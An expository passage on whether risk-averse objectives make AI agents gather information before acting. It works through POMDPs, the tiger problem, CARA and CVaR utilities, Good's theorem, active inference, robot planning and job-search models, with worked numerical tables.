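# Do risk-averse objectives make AI agents gather information before they act?

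## Acting when the state of the world is hidden

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Most agents cannot observe everything relevant to their choices. A drilling company does not know how much oil lies under a field, and a delivery robot may not know which floor it is on. An agent in this position can act on what it already believes, decline to act, or make an observation first, which may take time or money or expose the agent to danger.

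A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Engineers give machines objectives of this kind when avoiding a rare disaster matters more than a slightly better average result. Published work supports four different answers to whether risk aversion makes an agent gather more information before acting: it makes the agent look more; it makes the agent look less; the effect depends on what the agent would do if it could not look; and some forms of risk aversion lead an agent to refuse information even when there is no penalty for getting it. Sorting these out requires a model of choice with a hidden state, a penalty for observing, and a precise definition of "risk-averse".

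### A model of choice under partial observation

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Operations researchers developed it, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented it to AI researchers. The paper's motivating example is a robot in an office building that overshoots its turns and mistakes one kind of junction for another.

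A POMDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a set of observations o, and three functions. T(s, a, s') is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s'. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. O(s', a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s'. The agent never sees the state. It aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

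Since it cannot see the state, the agent works from a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b'(s') = O(s', a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action led to s', given the agent's previous belief. O(s', a, o) is the probability of observing o if action a led to s', and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

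Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example of an agent in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent initially considers those three equally likely, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). When it tries to step east, it moves east nine times in ten and west otherwise, but stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. If it does not see the goal after one attempt, its belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). If it still does not see the goal after a second attempt, its belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so it has learned just by moving that it is probably in the fourth square.

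This is why a POMDP does not distinguish between acting and looking. A robot that stops to ask for directions gains information but loses time, and one that drives into a dead end gains information by crashing. Here, a "look" means an action that the agent takes in order to obtain an observation, even if the action has other effects. The agent needs no memory beyond its belief because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, once it has computed the belief correctly, further detail about past actions and observations would not help. A policy is therefore a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

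Large problems force planners to approximate the best policy, so an agent can fail to gather information for reasons unrelated to its objective. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, describes this failure in POMCP, a popular planner that estimates the value of actions from random simulations. POMCP can skip an information-gathering action when the information only becomes useful much later, even if the optimal policy depends on that action. Pokharel added a term for entropy (a measure of uncertainty) to the rule the planner uses to pick actions to simulate, and reports significantly better results on a test problem set in a hallway. This change does not alter the agent's attitude to risk. The rest of the argument here concerns agents that plan correctly, so any change in how much information they gather must come from the objective.

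### Two problems and their risk-neutral solutions

The value of information is the most an agent would pay to get it before choosing, and it is negative if the agent would pay to avoid it. Decision analysts call this the buying price of information. For example, *On the Value of the Tail Event Information* (Bakır, 2025) studies what a risk-averse decision maker will pay to learn only whether an uncertain prospect will exceed some threshold.

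In one of the simplest cases, which this report calls the one-look problem, an agent can accept or decline a project that pays 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise. Declining pays 0. Before choosing, the agent can buy a perfect look, which reveals how the project would turn out.

Without the look, a risk-neutral agent accepts the project, which is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Accepting is therefore its default action, the one it chooses when it can't look. With the look, it accepts the good projects and declines the bad ones, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so it will pay up to 7 − 4 = 3 to look. All of that 3 comes from the 30% of cases where the project is bad and the look saves the agent from losing 10. In the other 70%, the agent pays for the look but still takes its default action.

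Imperfect looks are worth less than perfect ones, and some are worth nothing. If the look is correct 85% of the time, the project still has a 29% chance of success after a bad result. That is too low to go ahead, so the agent declines, and the look is worth 1.5. If the look is correct 65% of the time, the chance of success after a bad result is 56%, which is high enough to go ahead. The look is then worth nothing, because the agent goes ahead whatever the result.

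Kaelbling and colleagues introduced the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a reward is behind the other. The agent can listen as often as it likes before opening a door, and each listen correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Listening subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, opening the tiger's door subtracts 100, and opening the other door adds 10. In the version considered here, the agent must open exactly one door, once, and later rewards are not discounted.

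A blind guess has an expected reward of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. Each time the agent hears the tiger on one side, the odds that the tiger is there are multiplied by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, and hearing it on the other side cancels this. So the agent's belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, and the agent only has to choose the lead at which to stop listening. Each hearing moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, and the average number of hearings follows from this.

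| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Chance of the right door | Average number of hearings | Average payoff after listening costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.00 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

A risk-neutral agent waits for a lead of three. Raising the lead from two to three cuts the expected loss from mistakes by 2.72 and takes about 1.55 more hearings. Raising it from three to four cuts the loss by only another 0.49 and takes 1.46 more hearings.

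In the original game, which Kaelbling and colleagues solved, the best plan waits for a lead of two. The tiger moves to a random door after each opening, play continues, and future rewards are discounted, so listening also delays the next reward. Even without discounting, if each hearing and each opening takes one step, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, compared with about 0.98 for a lead of three. When hearing is less accurate, the best plan in their game waits for a larger lead, which is five at 65% accuracy.

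### Three ways to be risk-averse

All these figures are for an agent that cares only about averages. Risk aversion changes how an agent ranks gambles, and theorists have defined it in several ways that are not equivalent. A fair coin flip that pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails is enough to compare them. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent ranks equal to it. For this coin flip, it is 5 for a risk-neutral agent and lower for a risk-averse one.

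Classical decision theory represents risk aversion in the utility function. The agent maximises the average of u(w), where w is its wealth and u is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that, on this view, it can be rational to prefer a sure $5 to a coin flip for $10 only because gaining $10 has less than twice the utility of gaining $5.

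The concave function that does most of the work in what follows has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−a w), with certainty equivalent −(1/a) × ln E[exp(−a w)]

Here E is the average over outcomes. A larger a means more risk aversion, and the agent becomes risk-neutral as a approaches 0. At a = 0.1 the coin is worth 3.80. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that under CARA, the value an agent places on a gamble does not depend on the agent's current wealth. Taking a fee B from every outcome lowers the certainty equivalent by exactly B, so the value of information is the certainty equivalent of choosing after a free look minus the certainty equivalent of choosing now.

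Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance. At level q it is the average of the worst share q of outcomes:

CVaR_q(X) = (1/q) × ∫ F⁻¹(t) dt, for t running from 0 to q

where F⁻¹(t) is the outcome at the t-th quantile, counting up from the worst. In words, line up the outcomes from worst to best, keep the bottom share q, and average what remains. At q = 1 nothing drops out and the agent is risk-neutral. At q = 0.75 the agent keeps all of the tails and half of the heads, so the coin is worth 2.5 ÷ 0.75 = 3.33. At q = 0.5 or below it is worth nothing. (Some writers label the level by the share they discard, so a "95% CVaR" elsewhere may be q = 0.05 here.) In a problem with several steps one must also say whether CVaR applies once to the total or afresh at every step, which is called nested CVaR, and planning models differ on this.

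The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a third rule, risk-weighted expected utility. List the outcomes from worst to best as o1, o2, up to on. The value of the gamble is then

U(o1) + r(p2) × [U(o2) − U(o1)] + ... + r(pn) × [U(on) − U(on−1)]

where pi is the probability of doing at least as well as oi. The agent starts from the worst case and adds each possible improvement, but an improvement that has probability x gets the weight r(x). With r(x) = x the formula is ordinary expected utility. With r(x) = x², the main example that Campbell-Moore and Salow use, a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, and the coin is worth 2.50 even if utility is linear in money.

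CVaR also fits Buchak's formula, with utility linear in money and r equal to zero up to 1 − q, then rising linearly to one. CVaR and risk-weighted expected utility can both make an agent cautious without changing what any single outcome is worth to it, by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Concave utility instead changes what the outcomes are worth and still weights them by their probabilities. This difference determines whether the best-known theorem about the value of information applies.

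### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. I. J. Good replied ten years later in a three-page note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's central idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey.

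Good considered an agent that maximises expected utility and can either choose an act now or first make a free observation, update its belief by Bayes' rule, and then choose from the same acts. He proved that observing first never lowers expected utility, and strictly raises it unless some single act would be a best choice after every possible observation.

The proof is short. Write P(i) for the probability of state i, P(k | i) for the probability of observation k in that state, and u(i, j) for the utility of act j in state i. An agent that chooses now picks the act with the greatest expected utility, max_j Σ_i P(i) u(i, j). In each state the probabilities of the observations add up to one, so we can split this sum by observation without changing it:

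Choose now: max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(i) P(k | i) u(i, j)

An agent that looks first picks the best act separately for each k. After observation k, the probability of state i is P(i) P(k | i) ÷ P(k). Observation k itself comes up with probability P(k), which cancels the division, so in advance the agent expects

Look first: Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(i) P(k | i) u(i, j)

The two lines differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum over observations. Let m be the best act if the agent chooses now. After any observation k, m is still available, so the best act for k does at least as well as m. The sum over all observations is therefore at least as large in the second line as in the first, which proves the theorem. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes choosing now as giving the maximum of an average, and looking first as giving the average of the maxima. In the one-look problem,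 these are 4 and 7.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* offers an analogy with taxes. Suppose the United States government wants to maximise total net income and has a menu of tax regimes. It could impose the best single regime on the whole country, or it could give each state the regime that is best for that state. The second scheme does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in total. In this analogy, the states stand for observations and the tax regimes stand for acts.

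The algebra can also be shown as a graph of the expected utility of the agent's best act against its belief. Each act gives a straight line, and the agent always takes the highest one, so the graph is the upper edge of these lines. That edge is convex, which means it sags in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and rises towards the ends, where it is nearly certain. A look moves the belief to one side or the other but leaves its average where it was. The average of two points on a convex curve lies on or above the curve, so on average a look can't lower the expected utility of the best act. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reproduces Ramsey's own drawing of this from the 1920s. Kaelbling and colleagues prove that the value function of a POMDP with a finite number of steps is also convex, so the argument carries over to agents that plan many moves ahead.

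The proof works for any shape of u, whether linear or sharply concave, so the theorem covers a CARA agent with any value of a as well as a risk-neutral agent. The proof does assume that the agent maximises an expected utility. Agents that follow CVaR or Buchak's rule generally do not, and some of them will turn down free information.

Skyrms makes two further assumptions explicit. The first is that the observation does not change the state or the available acts. His example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The second is that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to exclude every cost of money, time and opportunity, a condition that few real observations meet. They add that the gain is only in expectation. A tip about a horse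 may still mislead the listener, and the theorem guarantees only that listening has at least as high an expected value beforehand as not listening.

The main limitation of Good's theorem for whether risk aversion makes agents look more is that it gives only the sign of the value of information. An expected-utility maximiser never assigns a negative value to a free look, but the theorem doesn't determine how large that value is, or whether it rises or falls as the agent becomes more averse to risk. For example, if one CARA agent has a = 0.01 and another has a = 0.1, neither would pay to avoid a free look, but the theorem doesn't determine which would pay more to get one. As a rises, the certainty equivalent of choosing now falls. The certainty equivalent of choosing after a look also falls, because the agent still faces a gamble over what it will find. The most the agent would pay for the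 look is the gap between the two, which widens or narrows depending on which falls faster.

The gain in expected utility, which Good's inequality compares, can't answer the question either. Utility has no common unit across agents, so comparisons between them have to use prices. Even for a single agent with exponential utility, the gain and the price can rank looks from different decision problems differently, as examples in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* show.

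*Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Bickel, 2008) cites a result that Mehrez proved in 1985 for a choice between accepting and rejecting. If accepting is worth no more on average than rejecting, a risk-averse agent never pays more for perfect information than a risk-neutral agent does. In the one-look problem, accepting is worth 4 on average and rejecting is worth 0, so the result doesn't apply, and a risk-averse agent might pay more or less than the 3 that a risk-neutral agent would pay.

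## The case that risk-averse agents look first

Gathering information usually causes a much smaller loss than a serious mistake does. Risk aversion gives large losses extra weight, so a risk-averse agent should be more willing than a risk-neutral agent to accept the small loss to avoid the large one. CARA utility makes this argument exact, and the argument holds in some problems.

### A higher standard of evidence

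Suppose an agent can decline a bet and get 0, or take it and win s with probability p and lose s otherwise (here s is the stake, in the same units as wealth). A CARA agent takes the bet if its expected utility is greater than the utility of declining, which is zero:

p × (1 − exp(−as)) + (1 − p) × (1 − exp(as)) > 0

Now exp(as) − 1 equals exp(as) × (1 − exp(−as)), so both terms contain the positive factor 1 − exp(−as). Dividing by it leaves p − (1 − p) × exp(as) > 0, and taking logarithms gives

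ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) > a × s

The left side is the log-odds of success. The agent acts only if the log-odds exceed its risk aversion times the stake. A risk-neutral agent (a = 0) needs only better than even odds, however large the stake.

On this scale, a favourable signal that is correct 85% of the time adds ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15), or about 1.73, and an unfavourable one subtracts the same amount. The table shows how many more favourable than unfavourable signals an agent needs if it starts from even odds.

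| a × s | Chance of success must exceed | Lead of 85% signals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 6 |

An agent with a = 0.1 therefore acts on a single signal when the stake is 10 but requires a lead of six when the stake is 100. Most people would want a careful machine to behave this way. In the one-look problem, where the stake is 10 and the project succeeds 70% of the time, the same agent requires a 73.1% chance of success, so it will not accept the project without looking.

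When the possible loss L differs from the possible gain G, the same steps give the condition that the odds p ÷ (1 − p) exceed (exp(aL) − 1) ÷ (1 − exp(−aG)). In the tiger problem, for example, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) reports that a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between opening a door and listening when it is 90% sure where the tiger is. This holds when one move remains, because opening the right door is then 11 better than listening and opening the wrong one is 99 worse, so the agent needs odds of 9 to 1. A risk-averse agent would need to be 99.7% sure with a = 0.05 and 99.997% sure with a = 0.1.

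So far, this result covers only whether an agent acts. An agent whose evidence falls short of the standard may gather more or decline to act, and the rule does not determine which. The argument that the agent will gather information first is therefore strongest when it cannot decline.

### When the agent must eventually act

In the single-round tiger problem, a CARA agent's best plan has the same form as the risk-neutral one, which *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes as listening until the belief about the tiger crosses a fixed threshold. Under CARA, what the agent has already spent on listening does not affect its later choices.

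The threshold does depend on a. After N hearings, the agent ends with 10 − N if it opens the right door and −100 − N if it opens the wrong one. Maximising CARA utility means making the average of exp(−a × wealth) as small as possible. In this problem, for any fixed lead, the number of hearings it takes to reach the lead is independent of whether the chosen door is right, so the average splits into two factors:

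E[exp(aN)] × [q × exp(−10a) + (1 − q) × exp(100a)]

where q is the chance of opening the right door. Waiting for a larger lead increases the first factor, which is the penalty for listening, and at first reduces the second, which is mostly the penalty for mistakes. At a = 0.1, exp(100a) is about 22,000 while exp(−10a) is about 0.37. A risk-neutral agent's lead of three leaves one chance in 183 of opening the tiger's door, and at this level of aversion that one chance contributes about 120 to the second factor.

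Computing the product for each lead gives the following best plans.

| a | Best lead | Average number of hearings | Chance of the tiger's door | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.24 | 1 in 183 | 5.16 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 5.70 | 1 in 1,032 | 3.85 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 7.14 | 1 in 5,844 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 11.43 | 1 in 1.06 million | −2.70 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 20.00 | 1 in 35 billion | −13.76 |

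Going from risk neutrality to a = 0.1 multiplies the average number of hearings by 2.7. Average reward falls from 5.16 to −1.43 because the penalties for listening now add up to more than the prize. The extra listening is still well justified by the agent's own objective, since stopping at a lead of three would give an agent with a = 0.1 a certainty equivalent of −52.4.

But the best lead then falls, from 19 at a = 0.3 to 3 at a = 0.4 and 2 at a = 0.5. Once a passes about 1.2, the agent opens a door without listening.

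This happens because listening is itself a gamble. Contradictory hearings cancel, so a session can run long before the agent reaches the lead it is waiting for. Very long sessions are rare, but each extra hearing multiplies the agent's disutility by exp(a). For a up to about 0.34, the probability of a long session shrinks faster than the disutility grows, for any lead. At a = 0.4 this is no longer true for leads of five or more, and the average disutility of waiting for them is infinite. At a = 1.2 even a single hearing is not worthwhile. It cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 15%, which multiplies the penalty for mistakes by 0.3, but it also multiplies that penalty by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. Such an agent's choice depends almost entirely on the worst outcome, which after listening is to meet the tiger anyway with the penalty for listening added.

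An agent with a = 0.4 is not absurdly timid by everyday standards. It values the coin flip for 10 at 1.69, compared with 3.80 for an agent with a = 0.1. So even when an agent cannot opt out of the problem, greater risk aversion makes it look more only up to a point, which depends on the costs and on the accuracy of the signals.

### Expected free energy

The tiger agent looks because looking helps it avoid a loss. Active inference, a framework that originated in neuroscience, makes reducing uncertainty part of the objective itself. Its agents choose actions by comparing the future they predict with the one they prefer. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) applies the framework to the tiger problem by recasting it as a maze, where the agent fetches a cue from a side arm instead of listening at a door.

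Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, give the general form of the objective, which is called expected free energy and which the agent minimises. Let Q(s) be the probability that a plan leads to state s, and let P(s) be a probability distribution that expresses the agent's preferences, with preferred states more probable. Then

G = Σ_s Q(s) × ln(Q(s) ÷ P(s)) + Σ_s Q(s) × H(o | s)

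The first sum, called risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution departs from the preferred one. The second is called ambiguity. In it, H(o | s) is the entropy of the observation when the state is s, which is high when the same state could produce many different observations. Da Costa and colleagues compare minimising ambiguity to a person who has lost their keys at night and searches first under the streetlight, where they can see.

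On this account, caution and curiosity come from a single objective. The demonstration uses a T-shaped maze. One of the two top arms pays $1,000 for each time step the agent spends there, and the other costs $1,000 per step. The agent starts in the middle with two moves and doesn't know which arm is which. The bottom arm pays nothing but contains a coloured cue that reveals where the reward is. Entering a top arm also reveals this, because the agent immediately gains or loses money.

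They compare three agents:

- The agent that minimises expected free energy goes to the cue and then to the reward, and ends with $1,000 for certain.
- The agent that maximises expected reward sees an average of $0 everywhere on its first move, so it picks at random and stays in the middle a quarter of the time.
- The agent that maximises expected reward plus information gain always leaves the middle, but it is indifferent between the safe cue and the two risky arms.

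Da Costa and colleagues compare the objectives on two separate properties, sensitivity to information and risk aversion. Expected free energy has both, expected reward has neither, and expected reward plus information gain has only sensitivity to information.

Risk and ambiguity are separate properties, and in their account the ambiguity term makes the agent look first, while the risk term steers it away from dangerous ways of looking. In their explanation of the maze, ambiguity counts against staying in the middle, and risk counts against entering a top arm. Staying in the middle and visiting the cue are equally safe, so an agent that minimised only risk would have no reason to prefer the cue on its first move. They classify one family of methods, control as inference, as minimising risk but not ambiguity.

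The risk term is also less risk-averse than its name suggests. It can be written as Σ Q(s) ln Q(s) − Σ Q(s) ln P(s), where the second sum is the average log-preference and works just like an average reward. In the maze, the log-preferences for the reward, the loss and everything else are 1,000, −1,000 and 0. A first move to the cue and a first move to a top arm each lead to two equally likely states whose log-preferences average 0, so the formula gives both moves the same risk. For the risk term to favour the cue, the loss must count for more than the gain. Da Costa and colleagues make this kind of change to the reward function of the other two agents. If the middle costs $1 and the loss is $1,001 instead of $1,000, both agents also go to the cue. The researchers regard such tuning as a poor substitute for a risk-averse objective, because small changes to a reward function can change behaviour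 unexpectedly in complex environments.

Measuring ambiguity by entropy has a similar problem. Entropy measures how noisy an observation is, so an observation that is always the same has zero entropy even if it is useless. The middle of the maze is therefore ambiguous only if the agent's model treats the missing cue as a random one.

The reward-maximising agent in this comparison also judges its first move only by its immediate reward. A risk-neutral agent that plans both moves, as agents in a POMDP do, would never stay in the middle, even without a bonus for information. Staying and then guessing is worth $0 on average, while the cue and the top arms are each worth $1,000 on average over the two moves. This agent has no preference between the cue, which leads to a sure $1,000, and a top arm, which leads to $2,000 or nothing with equal probability. Any CARA agent with a > 0 prefers the cue.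 The cue and both top arms reveal the location of the reward, so risk aversion here changes where the agent looks but not how much it learns.

### Robots that choose between observations

The tiger problem and the maze are toy examples. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) points out that the tiger problem lacks the meaningful dynamics common in robot tasks. A real robot usually has to go somewhere to get an observation, and the observation may fail.

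In 2015, Chaves, Walls and colleagues studied this case with a simulated underwater robot that inspects a ship's hull (*Risk Aversion in Belief-space Planning under Measurement Acquisition Uncertainty*). The robot's estimate of its position drifts as it swims, so it corrects the estimate by returning to a part of the hull it has already photographed and matching new images to old ones. A successful match is called a registration. On featureless stretches of hull, most attempts to match images fail.

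The robot's planner must decide which part to revisit. Earlier planners replaced each uncertain registration with its average contribution, so they predicted a single value for the final uncertainty about position. Chaves and colleagues instead treated the success or failure of each registration as random, which gives a spread of possible values. They then applied a concave utility function to W = T − (final uncertainty), where T is the largest acceptable uncertainty, set at 0.05, and W is in effect the robot's wealth. They used a power function instead of CARA so that the robot becomes more risk-averse as W approaches zero, and they set the risk aversion parameter at 4, where 0 would be neutral.

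The planner faced the same choice at two points in the mission. Path A led to images that were hard to match but corrected a lot of drift when they matched. Path B led to images that matched reliably but corrected less drift.

| | Early, path A | Early, path B | Late, path A | Late, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible registrations | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 |
| Average chance of success | 23.2% | 80.4% | 27.6% | 89.3% |
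| Predicted average final uncertainty | 0.0293 | 0.0305 | 0.0446 | 0.0450 |

At the early decision, both the old planner and the risk-averse one chose path A, and only 2 of 1,000 simulated runs of that path ended above the threshold. At the later decision, the robot had further to travel and its uncertainty was closer to the threshold. The old planner chose A again, and 147 of 1,000 runs ended above the threshold. The risk-averse planner chose B, which was slightly longer and had a slightly higher average uncertainty but stayed safely below the threshold.

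Whether the risk-averse robot looked more depends on the measure. It planned 33 registration attempts on path B, compared with 35 on path A, but could expect roughly three times as many to succeed. Multiplying attempts by their average chance of success gives about 29 successful registrations on path B and about 10 on path A. Path B was still predicted to leave the robot slightly more uncertain on average, because each registration there reduces uncertainty less. The attempt counts come from the planner's predictions, while the simulations measured final uncertainty, which is an outcome of looking. The robot was gathering images on both paths, so the comparison does not test whether risk aversion makes a robot more likely to look in the first place.

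A simpler example in the same paper shows the trade-off more clearly. A sensor can sit near one of two sources. A successful measurement of the first gives ten times as much information as one of the second, but measurements of the first succeed at most 20% of the time. The risk-neutral planner puts the sensor beside the first source, which gives twice as much information on average. The risk-averse planner puts it beside the second, where every measurement succeeds.

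This is good evidence that a risk-averse planner prefers dependable observations. Such an agent would be less likely to lack information at a critical moment, which is much of what people want from an agent that "looks first". It is weaker evidence that the agent gathers more information in total.

### Acting less under uncertainty

The other engineering argument comes from control theory. Some controllers act more weakly under uncertainty, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. If a controller learns about a system by acting on it, weaker actions can give it less information. An objective that prevented the turn-off might therefore keep the controller learning.

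In *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, Watson and Peters (2021) find the turn-off in their own method, which treats choosing actions as a problem of statistical inference. The method computes a feedback gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to deviations from its planned course, and this gain shrinks as uncertainty about the state grows. They also show that the inference approach is inherently risk-seeking because it gives little weight to unlikely trajectories.

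Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, take the argument further and suggest that risk-averse control counteracts the turn-off. They use an exponential objective in which a parameter σ is positive for a risk-seeking controller, zero for a neutral one and negative for a risk-averse one. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Watson and Peters give the adjustment that this makes to the value function. With a single state variable, it is

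P′ = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ P + σΣ)

where P is the weight that a neutral controller places on future deviations and Σ is the variance of the random disturbances. Take P = 1 and Σ = 0.5. A risk-seeking controller with σ = 1 uses a weight of 0.67, so it corrects deviations less strongly. A risk-averse controller with σ = −1 uses a weight of 2 and corrects them more strongly. At σ = −2 the denominator is zero and the calculation breaks down. Watson and colleagues note this fragility and call the reversal of the turn-off "artificial".

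Neither paper tests a risk-averse controller. Watson and Peters use two swing-up tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and report the results as costs. Both tasks are fully observed, so the controller has no hidden state to look for. The closest experiment is by Watson and colleagues, in which a simulated quadcopter performs a somersault while estimating its state from noisy sensors. They compared their risk-seeking method with a standard risk-neutral one over 50 random seeds, using feedback for both. With good sensors, their method had the lower cost, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 40.0 and 41.0, against 48.7 and 68.4 for the neutral method. With poor sensors, its costs rose to between 113.4 and 126.0, while those of the neutral method were between 53.9 and 73.3. Watson and colleagues attribute the reversal to their controller reducing its actions as its uncertainty increased. This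 suggests that the turn-off can worsen performance. It does not show that a risk-averse controller would do better than a neutral one, and the experiment measured tracking cost, not how much either controller learned.

Acting more strongly also does not necessarily gather more information. The formula for P′ applies to linear systems with known dynamics. If such a system has ordinary Gaussian sensor noise, the controller's actions do not affect the accuracy of the state estimate, so responding more strongly to deviations yields no extra information about the state. Stronger action can be informative when the dynamics are unknown, but probing the system in this way carries its own risks.

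## The case that risk-averse agents look less

Greater risk aversion makes looking less attractive to an agent that already holds something safe, such as savings or a job offer, and would look only to find a risk worth taking. Many agents are in this position. They lose nothing by staying put, whereas looking is a gamble because it uses resources and may not turn up anything better. The argument for looking first fits an agent that is about to take a risk, since a look is then a small, sure loss that protects it from a large, uncertain one.

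### Information that the agent would barely use

Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017), in *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, prove a version of this claim for investors. Their investor has a prior belief p over a finite set of states of the world and can buy any asset whose average payoff under p is zero or less. Every asset is therefore at best a fair bet, so a risk-averse investor with no further information buys nothing. Before investing, she can pay for a signal, which changes her belief from p to q.

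In this setting, one investor will buy every signal that another would buy, whatever the wealth of each, if and only if the first is uniformly less risk-averse. The "if" direction has a short proof. Buying a signal and then investing on it amounts to a single gamble, and the alternative is to keep one's current wealth. If the more risk-averse investor prefers the gamble, the less risk-averse one must prefer it too, and she may be able to do better still by choosing different investments.

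For CARA investors, the result becomes a formula. A signal s that moves the belief from p to q_s allows the investor to make bets with a certainty equivalent of d(p‖q_s) ÷ a, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p ln(p ÷ q_s). The most she will pay for the signal is

−(1/a) × ln Σ_s P(s) exp(−d(p‖q_s))

where P(s) is the probability of signal s. The logarithm does not depend on a, so doubling an investor's risk aversion halves the price she will pay. Cabrales and colleagues also use the formula in reverse. For a given signal and price, they solve for the level of a at which a CARA investor is indifferent, and they call this level the normalized value of the purchase. Any investor whose risk aversion is above that level at all levels of wealth rejects the purchase, and any investor whose risk aversion never exceeds it accepts.

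Suppose two states are equally likely and the signal is correct 85% of the time. Each signal then has a divergence of 0.337, and the investor's best response is to bet 0.867 ÷ a on the state the signal favours.

| a | Amount the investor bets | Most she will pay for the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86.7 | 33.7 |
| 0.05 | 17.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The signal is equally accurate in every row, but it is worth less to the more risk-averse investors because they would bet less on it. Using published estimates of household wealth and risk aversion in rich countries, Cabrales and colleagues roughly estimate that everyone they consider would pay about $670 for an 85% signal about a coming recession, and that no one would pay more than about $185,000.

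The ability to choose the size of the bet matters a great deal in this model. If a signal always rules out at least one state, every CARA investor buys it at any price, because she can bet without limit against the ruled-out state. But the most an agent will pay for information also falls with risk aversion when the stake is fixed. Cabrales and colleagues show this for a businessperson who can back a technology startup that loses money on average. Suppose the probabilities in the one-look problem are reversed, so that the project pays 10 with probability 0.3 and loses 10 otherwise. Nobody accepts it without looking, so a perfect look is like a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning 10. A risk-neutral agent pays up to 3.00 for it, an agent with a = 0.1 up to 2.10, and an agent with a = 0.5 up to 0.71.

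The result does not hold if the investment is attractive without information, as a counterexample from Cabrales and colleagues shows. For $1, an investor can buy an asset that returns $10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and for $0.50 she can learn the outcome first. If her risk aversion, a, is below about 0.23, she invests without looking. Between 0.23 and about 4.6, she buys the information, and above 4.6 she neither buys the information nor invests. As her risk aversion rises, she starts looking and later stops, so whether she looks depends on what she would do without the information as well as on how risk-averse she is.

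### Search and experiment as gambles

Economists often describe job search with a model in which offers arrive one at a time and the searcher pays for each new one. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and costs 2 to obtain. The searcher can stop at any time and take the best offer so far. The best policy is to stop at the first offer that reaches a reservation value R, where the searcher is indifferent between taking R and paying for one more offer X. For a CARA searcher, this means

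exp(−aR) = exp(2a) × E[exp(−a × max(X, R))]

The left side is the disutility of stopping with R. The right side is the average disutility of paying 2 and then keeping the better of the two offers. For a risk-neutral searcher, the average improvement, (100 − R)² ÷ 200, must equal the cost of 2, so R = 80. Solving the equation for other values of a gives the following values of R.

| a | Reservation value | Average number of offers seen |
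|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 78.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 76.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 62.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 34.8 | 1.5 |

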